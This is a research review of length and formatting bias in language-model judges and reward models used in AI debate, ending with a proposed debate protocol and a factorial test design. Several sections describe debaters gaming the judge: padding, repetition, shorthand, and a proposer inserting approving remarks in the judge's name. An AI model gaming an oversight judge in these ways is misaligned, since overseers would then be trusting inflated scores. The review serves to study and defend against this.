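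A different problem is that some judges understand long arguments less well than short ones, and worked examples can help with this. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, asked four models from 2024 to rank the arguments from 19 online debates by strength. The models saw the arguments in order but weren't told which ones attacked or supported which. For comparison, the researchers computed each argument's strength from a map of those relations. Every argument starts at 0.5. Supporting arguments raise its score and attacking ones lower it, and stronger arguments have more influence.

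With a plain prompt, the models' rankings correlated with the computed rankings at 0.42 for the shortest quarter of the arguments, but at only 0.11 for the second-longest quarter. When the prompt included three worked examples with step-by-step analysis, the correlation was between 0.63 and 0.69 for every quarter. With step-by-step reasoning but no examples, the correlations ranged from only 0.16 to 0.31.

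These figures measure how a judge's mistakes vary with length, not whether it prefers longer text. A judge that misreads long arguments could rank them too low as easily as too high. The computed strengths also don't depend on whether an argument is true, so a model could match them perfectly and still accept a well-supported falsehood.

### Removing length from inside a reward model

Better instructions don't help with a reward model that simply outputs a number, but a developer with access to the model's internals can edit those instead. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested such edits on five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. They had a language model write three solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a wrong one (184 words on average), a correct one of similar length (171 words), and a longer version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model with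 no length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is short or long.

The oldest of the five reward models, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but it usually scored the correct solution higher than the wrong one when the correct one was long. If Fein and colleagues had tested it only with long correct solutions, it would have seemed good at mathematics. Several newer models, which their developers had trained on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, had the opposite fault and marked long correct solutions down, sometimes below shorter wrong ones.

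A reward model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and computes the reward from it. Fein and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the long correct solutions, subtracted the average for the short correct ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction p that represents verbosity. They then removed that direction from the hidden state h of every answer:

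h′ = h − (p · h)p.

If p pointed due east on a map, the formula would move every answer to the same east–west position and leave its north–south position unchanged. The reward could then no longer depend on east–west position.

The edit narrowed the gap between long and short correct solutions in both kinds of model. Fein and colleagues report no loss of accuracy on short correct solutions, even in models that had learned to favour brevity. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers don't consider this a meaningful loss because it is within a margin of 5 points, but that margin is about as wide as the gap between the first and fifth models on the test's leaderboard.

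They also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems. The edit reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length bias apparently had little effect on these models' accuracy on this task.

The direction doesn't transfer perfectly between tasks. To choose among answers to everyday instructions, Fein and colleagues built a new direction from everyday answers. The method also requires access to the model's hidden states, which developers usually don't have when they rent a judge from another company.

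### When judges confer

Some developers use several model judges, hoping that the judges' errors will cancel out. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of combining them. In the first, a discussion, a judge scores two answers, a critic whose instructions encourage disagreement responds, and the judge may revise its scores, for up to three rounds. In the second, a meta-judge reads the verdicts that two to four models reached separately, and either selects one or writes its own.

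To measure length bias, the researchers lengthened the second answer in each pair and recorded how often the verdict stayed the same. Earlier human checks had found that this method of lengthening added little quality. Judges working alone kept their verdict 72% to 79% of the time. One round of discussion lowered that share by about 8 points on average, and two more rounds did not restore it. The drop occurred in every pairing of judge and critic, including those with the largest model, DeepSeek-V3. Meta-judges stayed within about 2 points of single judges, and meta-judges that wrote their own verdicts showed no significant change.

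Some of the drop may be general instability, because the measure counts every changed verdict, even a change towards the shorter answer. Verdicts also became less stable when Ma and colleagues swapped the order of the answers or told the judges which one most people preferred. A critic that is supposed to disagree may lead a judge to change its verdict whether or not anything else changes, and repeating the discussion with unaltered answers would show how often that happens. A developer who wants several opinions should still probably collect them separately, because discussion did not reduce the effect of padding.

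### Training against a corrected score

A correction that works on existing answers may stop working once a model is trained on the corrected score. There is little direct evidence on this, since neither Dubois and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues trained a model on their corrected scores, and choosing the best of 64 answers is a milder test of a correction than training.

A model that no longer gained from length could still exploit other weaknesses in the judge. In the same five reward models, Fein and colleagues found that accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. A similar edit reduced the penalty for uncertainty, but it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without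 also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm.

Judges can also be biased towards formatting. On a sample of 30 pairs, the four judges in Soumik's study that favoured headings and bullet points chose them 73% to 97% of the time, whereas two human readers did so 57% of the time. A debater could therefore replace padding with bullet points and a confident tone. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, the proposer learned to add approving remarks in the judge's name, and correcting for length would not have removed the benefit of those remarks.

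The regression would also weaken during training. In the invented example with φ = 1.2, the first standard deviation of extra length lowers the model's corrected score by 0.91 on the scale of the sum, the second by another 0.24, and the third by only 0.04. Beyond that point, extra length lowers the score by almost nothing, so padding would help the critic again if the judge's real bias keeps growing with length. The penalty in Kenton and colleagues' runs rises with every word over the limit, without a ceiling.

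A regression also needs both long and short texts to compare. If training makes every critique long, the regression can't reliably estimate how the judge would treat a short one. A developer could instead estimate φ periodically from padding tests, which change a text's length but not its content. This would also avoid subtracting credit for real content. However, the estimate would depend on how the test pads the text, and a trained debater may pad more persuasively.

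### Keeping the detail means reading it

Correcting the score lets an honest debater use 200 words to explain a subtle fault, where a cap of 100 might have excluded the decisive step. But the judge has to read everything, including the padding, which takes a person's time and may also lower accuracy. Sanayei and colleagues also ran their ranking task on the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. With a prompt that used worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, the models' correlation with the computed ranking was 0.43 for the act with 11 arguments, but 0.28 and 0.33 for the acts with 33 and 39. The acts differ in more than size, but the models also did better on the short act with every other prompt.

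Adjusting a score cannot recover a fact that the judge overlooked. If the judge misses the one sentence about line 212 among six hundred words of praise for the program, subtracting a length term makes the verdict less favourable to the longer side. The same amount would be subtracted in a debate of the same lengths where the longer side was right. Errors in opposite directions can cancel over a leaderboard's 805 instructions, but the decision to release a program may depend on a single verdict.

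## Combining the rules and testing them

Several published systems combine court-like roles with some control on the amount of text. To find out whether a word budget or a ban on repetition is worth having, a developer needs a comparison that changes only that rule, and such comparisons are rare.

### Systems modelled on courts

*Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) describes PROCLAIM, a system that checks claims about COVID-19. One model argues for the claim as plaintiff and another against it as defence. Before they start, both sides search medical abstracts. A model scores each item from 0 to 1 for relevance and for credibility, and the system admits the item if the product of the two scores exceeds 0.5. In each round, both sides look for more evidence and argue from it, and either may ask for an expert witness. After up to ten rounds, they swap positions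 and debate again. Three judges, each a different model, then read both transcripts and vote.

PROCLAIM has a novelty filter, which rejects a newly found passage if it is too close in meaning to one both sides already have. This excludes duplicate evidence but not repeated arguments, so the plaintiff can make the same point about one abstract in every round. A debate can also end early, for example when new evidence runs out or when the scores the two sides give their own arguments stop changing. Of 360 debates, 179 ended because the scores stopped changing and only 11 because the evidence ran out.

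The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time and tested each version on the same 120 claims.

| Version | Correct verdicts out of 120 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98 | 210,900 |
| No further searches during the debate | 89 | 188,900 |
| No swapping of sides | 93 | 147,300 |
| One judge instead of three | 94 | 195,900 |
| No self-scoring | 97 | 247,300 |
| Plain debate with one judge | 86 | 18,900 |

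The full system got 12 more claims right than plain debate but used eleven times as many tokens. It also got fewer right than a single call to GPT-5-mini, the model that plays the plaintiff, which got 103 right with retrieved abstracts and no debate.

None of these versions tests a rule on volume by itself. Stopping further searches also removed the novelty filter and cut the maximum from ten rounds to three, so any of these changes could explain the nine lost claims. Removing self-scoring comes closest to such a test. Debates then ran 29% longer and the system got one fewer claim right, which suggests that the extra rounds helped little. But the self-scores also guided the search for evidence, so length wasn't the only thing that changed. Accuracy in three runs of the full system ranged from 79% to 95%, so a difference of a few claims could easily be chance.

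*The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench* (Johnson, Bilgin and Licato, 2026) compares debates about contracts with and without a judge. Adding the judge improved accuracy in all three set-ups, each of which used a single model throughout. The debates had two rounds either way, so the gain reflects the judge and not a limit on length. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), which simulates a juvenile court, fixes the debate at seven turns and uses about 9,100 tokens per case, compared with 500 to 800 for an ordinary prompt. That comparison changes the roles, the turns and the amount of text all at once, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

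### Stopping early and filtering repeats

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) did test a length rule on its own. In one version of the system, two advocates defend competing answers for up to five rounds, and a judge scores them after each round. The debate stops when the gap between the scores settles or the text exceeds a token budget, and a jury of models then votes. In 1,200 evaluations, 58% of debates stopped by the second round, and stopping early used 40% fewer tokens than always running five rounds. When the researchers made settled debates continue, only 6% of verdicts changed, mostly in near-ties.

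Later rounds therefore made little difference to the verdicts, but this doesn't show that stopping early reduces length bias. The paper's abstract says D3 reduces this bias, but the bias tests it describes cover answer order and a model's preference for answers from its own family.

Other systems limit volume in cooperative debates, where several models work toward a shared answer. *S²-MAD* (2025) passes the models only viewpoints that aren't redundant, which greatly reduces the number of tokens and keeps accuracy competitive on five benchmarks. So dropping repeats need not reduce accuracy much, but a cooperative debate gives models no incentive to disguise a repeat as something new, as a competitive one might.

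*HCP-MAD* (2026) stops a debate when two models keep swapping answers or when each keeps its own. The second condition wouldn't work for debaters with assigned sides, who have to keep their answers throughout. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) instead trains a separate model to decide after each round whether to continue. Before training, the moderator used nearly all five available rounds. Afterwards it used far fewer, but still allowed more for harder questions. A judge allowed to stop a debate early might therefore need training to do so sensibly.

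*Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) comes closest to testing a rule against repetition. Four models debated 71 motions in six languages over eight turns, with and without an instruction to add at least one new argument, example or other consideration in every turn. Most turns had exactly five sentences, and each sentence had to be under 50 words. Because the length was nearly fixed, any difference between the two conditions should come mostly from the instruction.

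Lai compared each claim with the most similar earlier claim in the same debate. The instruction lowered the average similarity in every language, but a separate model did not always judge the debates to be correspondingly better. The motions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction helps a judge find the truth.

The similarity score would also make a poor screener on its own. It can't distinguish a rebuttal from a repeat, and it agreed only weakly with human labels for individual pairs of claims. Chinese debates scored higher than English ones under all three language-processing models Lai used to measure similarity, so a screener that used the same threshold for both languages could delete more from Chinese debates.

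### How the rules affect one another

A word budget already discourages repetition. Two repeats of a 20-word point use 27% of a 150-word turn but only 7% of a 600-word turn. Under the tighter budget, a debater with anything else to say has a reason to make the point once, so a screener may find little to remove. It could still delete useful passages by mistake, and could then do more harm than good. The screener would remain useful if repeating a point persuades the judge more than making a new one, because the debater would then repeat it despite the budget.

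A ban on new points in rebuttals means a debater needs more words in its opening. Suppose a critic has found five faults and needs 40 words to explain each. With three turns of 100 words and no ban, it can raise two faults, then two more, then the last. With the ban, it has to drop three unless the opening limit rises to 200 words. It may also add weak points to its opening in case one becomes important later. Lai's instruction to say something new in every turn would conflict with the ban, so a developer who wants both should apply the instruction only to openings.

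Deleting text can make one side's argument shorter than the other's. If both sides write 150 words and the screener removes 40 from one of them, the judge compares 110 words with 150, and a judge with a length bias may favour the longer one. Letting the debater write 40 new words would restore the balance, but the debater could then repeat points without penalty and keep trying until a repeat got through. If the debater can't replace the words, repetition is penalised, but a debater whose text is wrongly deleted loses both the point and the space to make it again.

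### A complete protocol

The protocol below combines the three rules for a debate between a proposer and a critic. Nobody has tested it, and its numbers are starting points.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Openings | 200 words per side, written simultaneously |
| Rebuttals | 100 words per side, written simultaneously |
| What counts | All visible words, with each symbol in a formula counted as a word; private reasoning is free |
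| Quotations | Up to 60 further words per turn, if a program finds the exact text in the source |
| Overlong drafts | One chance to shorten the draft, after which a program cuts it at the last complete sentence within the limit |
| Repetition | Two objections per side; a side loses one only when the screener rejects it |
| New points | Not allowed in rebuttals, except as an answer to the other side's opening |
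| Extra words | Up to two extra rounds of 60 words per side; the side that asks gives up 0.1, where a win is worth 1 |

Without quotations or extra rounds, the judge reads up to 600 words of argument. This is about as much as people read in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, but the openings here are longer because of the ban on new points. The rules include no separate closing turn, partly because debaters may not need one. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debaters used about 85% of their 128-token rebuttal allowance but only about 15% of their 64-token closing allowance.

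Each side sees the other's turn before the judge does and can object to a repeat by quoting both versions. The screener deletes the later version if it adds no evidence, reasoning or answer to an objection, but keeps a repeat of a point from an earlier turn if the other side has ignored that point. Deleted words still count towards the word limit. The protocol limits the number of failed objections rather than deducting words for them, because a side that objects to a rebuttal may have no words left to lose.

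The side that asks for an extra round writes first, and the other side replies. This lets a debater raise a serious fault that it noticed too late for its opening. If both sides ask for the round, a random draw decides which of them gives up some of its reward for it. When the verdicts don't serve as rewards, the debaters have no reward to give up, so the judge decides whether to allow the round.

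With the file-deleting program, the debate could go as follows.

1. The proposer uses all 200 words of its opening. It writes that the program makes a copy before it deletes anything, and later that "Users' files are always backed up first." The critic objects, and the screener deletes the seven-word repeat.
2. The critic's opening takes 70 words to explain that line 212 deletes the folder while the copy is still running in the background.
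3. The proposer's rebuttal uses 100 words and introduces Tuesday's log, in which the copy finished three minutes before the deletion. The log is new evidence, but the rule allows it because it answers the point about line 212.
4. The critic's rebuttal takes 50 words to explain that starting a copy first doesn't mean finishing it first. The critic can't mention the log, because both sides write their rebuttals at the same time.
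5. The critic gives up 0.1 for an extra round and uses 40 words to point out that Tuesday's test folder was unusually small. The proposer replies in 60.

The judge reads 513 words, 353 from the proposer and 160 from the critic. The protocol limits this gap but doesn't remove it, so a judge that favours the longer side could still approve the program.

### A factorial test

In a factorial experiment, researchers test every combination of several changes. Three rules that can each be on or off give eight combinations. Researchers should use the same questions for all eight, so that no rule appears to work only because it was tested on easier questions. They also need to know the correct answers.

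In each debate, the researchers choose at random whether the correct or incorrect side has to pad its argument. They also show each side first in half the debates. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* used a similar design, but it fixed the speaking order within each story, and its longer versions added a reason, which the padding here should not do.

The researchers should instruct the debater to pad its turns rather than add the padding themselves afterwards. Under a word budget, a debater that has to pad must leave out something useful. It might then lose votes, which would count in the budget's favor. When the budget is off, the researchers should still set a generous limit, such as 600 words per turn, to keep transcripts readable.

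Let a_T be the judge's accuracy when the side that is right pads its argument, and a_F its accuracy when the side that is wrong does. Then

accuracy = (a_T + a_F) / 2

shift = (a_T − a_F) / 2.

The shift is how far padding moves verdicts towards the padded side. Suppose that without a rule a_T is 76% and a_F is 54%, so accuracy is 65% and the shift is 11 points. With the rule, a_T falls to 64% and a_F rises to 56%. This cuts the shift to 4 points but also lowers accuracy to 60%. A developer who measured only the shift would adopt a rule that makes the judge less accurate.

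The researchers should also count wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that wrong approvals do more harm in training because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while wrong rejections only withhold a reward. In the three pairings where debate helped, it cut the rate of wrong approvals by 7 to 10 points. A word budget that is too small for the critics could reverse that gain without changing overall accuracy much.

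### How many judgments the test needs

The usual standard is 80% power at 5% significance. This means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size, and a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. To compare two proportions, p₁ and p₂, that differ by d, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

judgments. Near even odds, the part in square brackets is about 0.5. If padding raises a side's chance of winning by 11 points compared with no padding, then n = 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.11², or about 325 judgments with padding and 325 without.

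Showing that a rule halves the shift from 11 points to 5.5 takes many more judgments. The test now needs four groups, with and without padding and with and without the rule, and it has to detect a 5.5-point difference between the shift without the rule and the shift with it. Each group needs 7.85 × 1 / 0.055², or about 2,600 judgments. That is eight times as many per group, because halving the effect multiplies the number by four and adding two groups doubles it.

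The researchers can use far fewer debates if they pad one side in every debate and compare accuracy when the padded side is correct (a_T) with accuracy when it is incorrect (a_F). Moving the padding from the correct side to the incorrect side changes accuracy by twice the shift, so the effect is easier to detect.

| Question | Padding compared with no padding | Right side padded compared with wrong side padded |
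|---|---|---|
| Does padding shift verdicts by 11 points? | 325 in each of 2 groups | 81 in each of 2 groups |
| Does a rule halve that shift? | 2,600 in each of 4 groups | 650 in each of 4 groups |
| Does a rule that halves the shift lose this benefit when another rule is on? | 5,200 in each of 8 groups | 1,300 in each of 8 groups |

The Brown study compared padded sides in this way, but only 72 people read its longer versions, and it needed about 160 to reliably detect an 11-point shift. Some debates without padding are still needed to measure the judge's ordinary accuracy and to check whether padding helps the wrong side more than the right one.

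A factorial experiment doesn't need a separate sample for each rule. Every rule is on in half the debates, so the same 2,600 judgments are enough to test whether each rule halves the shift on average. Testing whether a screener still helps once there is a word budget takes about 10,400 judgments. Readers in the Brown study earned $4.50 each, before bonuses. At that rate, if each person judges one debate, 2,600 judgments would cost about $12,000 and 10,400 about $47,000. Many developers will therefore use model judges for most of the test and people for the most important comparisons.

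### Repeated verdicts from one model

The sample sizes assume independent judgments. A researcher can cheaply collect thousands of verdicts from one model, but if the model misunderstands a debate once, it will probably misunderstand it again. More votes on the same debate improve the estimate of how the model judges that debate, but they don't show how it judges others.

If each debate receives m votes and the correlation between votes on the same debate is ρ, the number of independent judgments they are worth is

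total votes / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If a model votes eight times on each of 325 debates, it casts 2,600 votes. If ρ is 0.6, those votes are equivalent to 2,600 / 5.2, or 500, independent judgments. Adding more votes per debate, however many, could never raise that number above about 540.

Debates on the same question also resemble one another. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* collected more than 75,000 model verdicts, but all of them were on the same 100 pairs of statements on ten topics. To account for this problem, Lai resampled whole motions when calculating margins of error, which keeps everything about one motion together. The factorial test should resample whole questions in the same way. A test with one judge model can only show how the rules affect that model, so the researchers should repeat it with several.

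### Testing again during training

A rule that works on an untrained debater may fail on a trained one. An untrained debater pads because the researchers tell it to, and in the way they describe, while a trained debater learns whatever helps it win. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic without a word limit, it learned by itself to write longer and longer critiques. Under a strict word limit, it might instead learn to write in shorthand or invent short, alarming claims.

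The developer should train debaters with and without the rules, pausing at intervals to repeat the test on new questions with the partly trained debaters. The test should measure the proposer's own accuracy as well as the judge's. Each training run counts as a single observation, however many debates it contains, because a habit that develops early in a run can affect everything after it. Training three times with each of the eight combinations would take 24 runs, so most developers would have to choose a few combinations based on the results from untrained debaters.

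The developer could also make the opposite mistake and drop a rule that shows no benefit until training begins. For example, untrained debaters may seldom repeat themselves, so a screener would have almost nothing to remove, yet it could stop a debater from learning to repeat itself later. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that rebuttals barely change verdicts, but notes that they might still be useful in training. The developer should therefore use the test on untrained debaters to reject rules that lower accuracy, and keep harmless ones for the training runs even if they don't yet reduce the shift.
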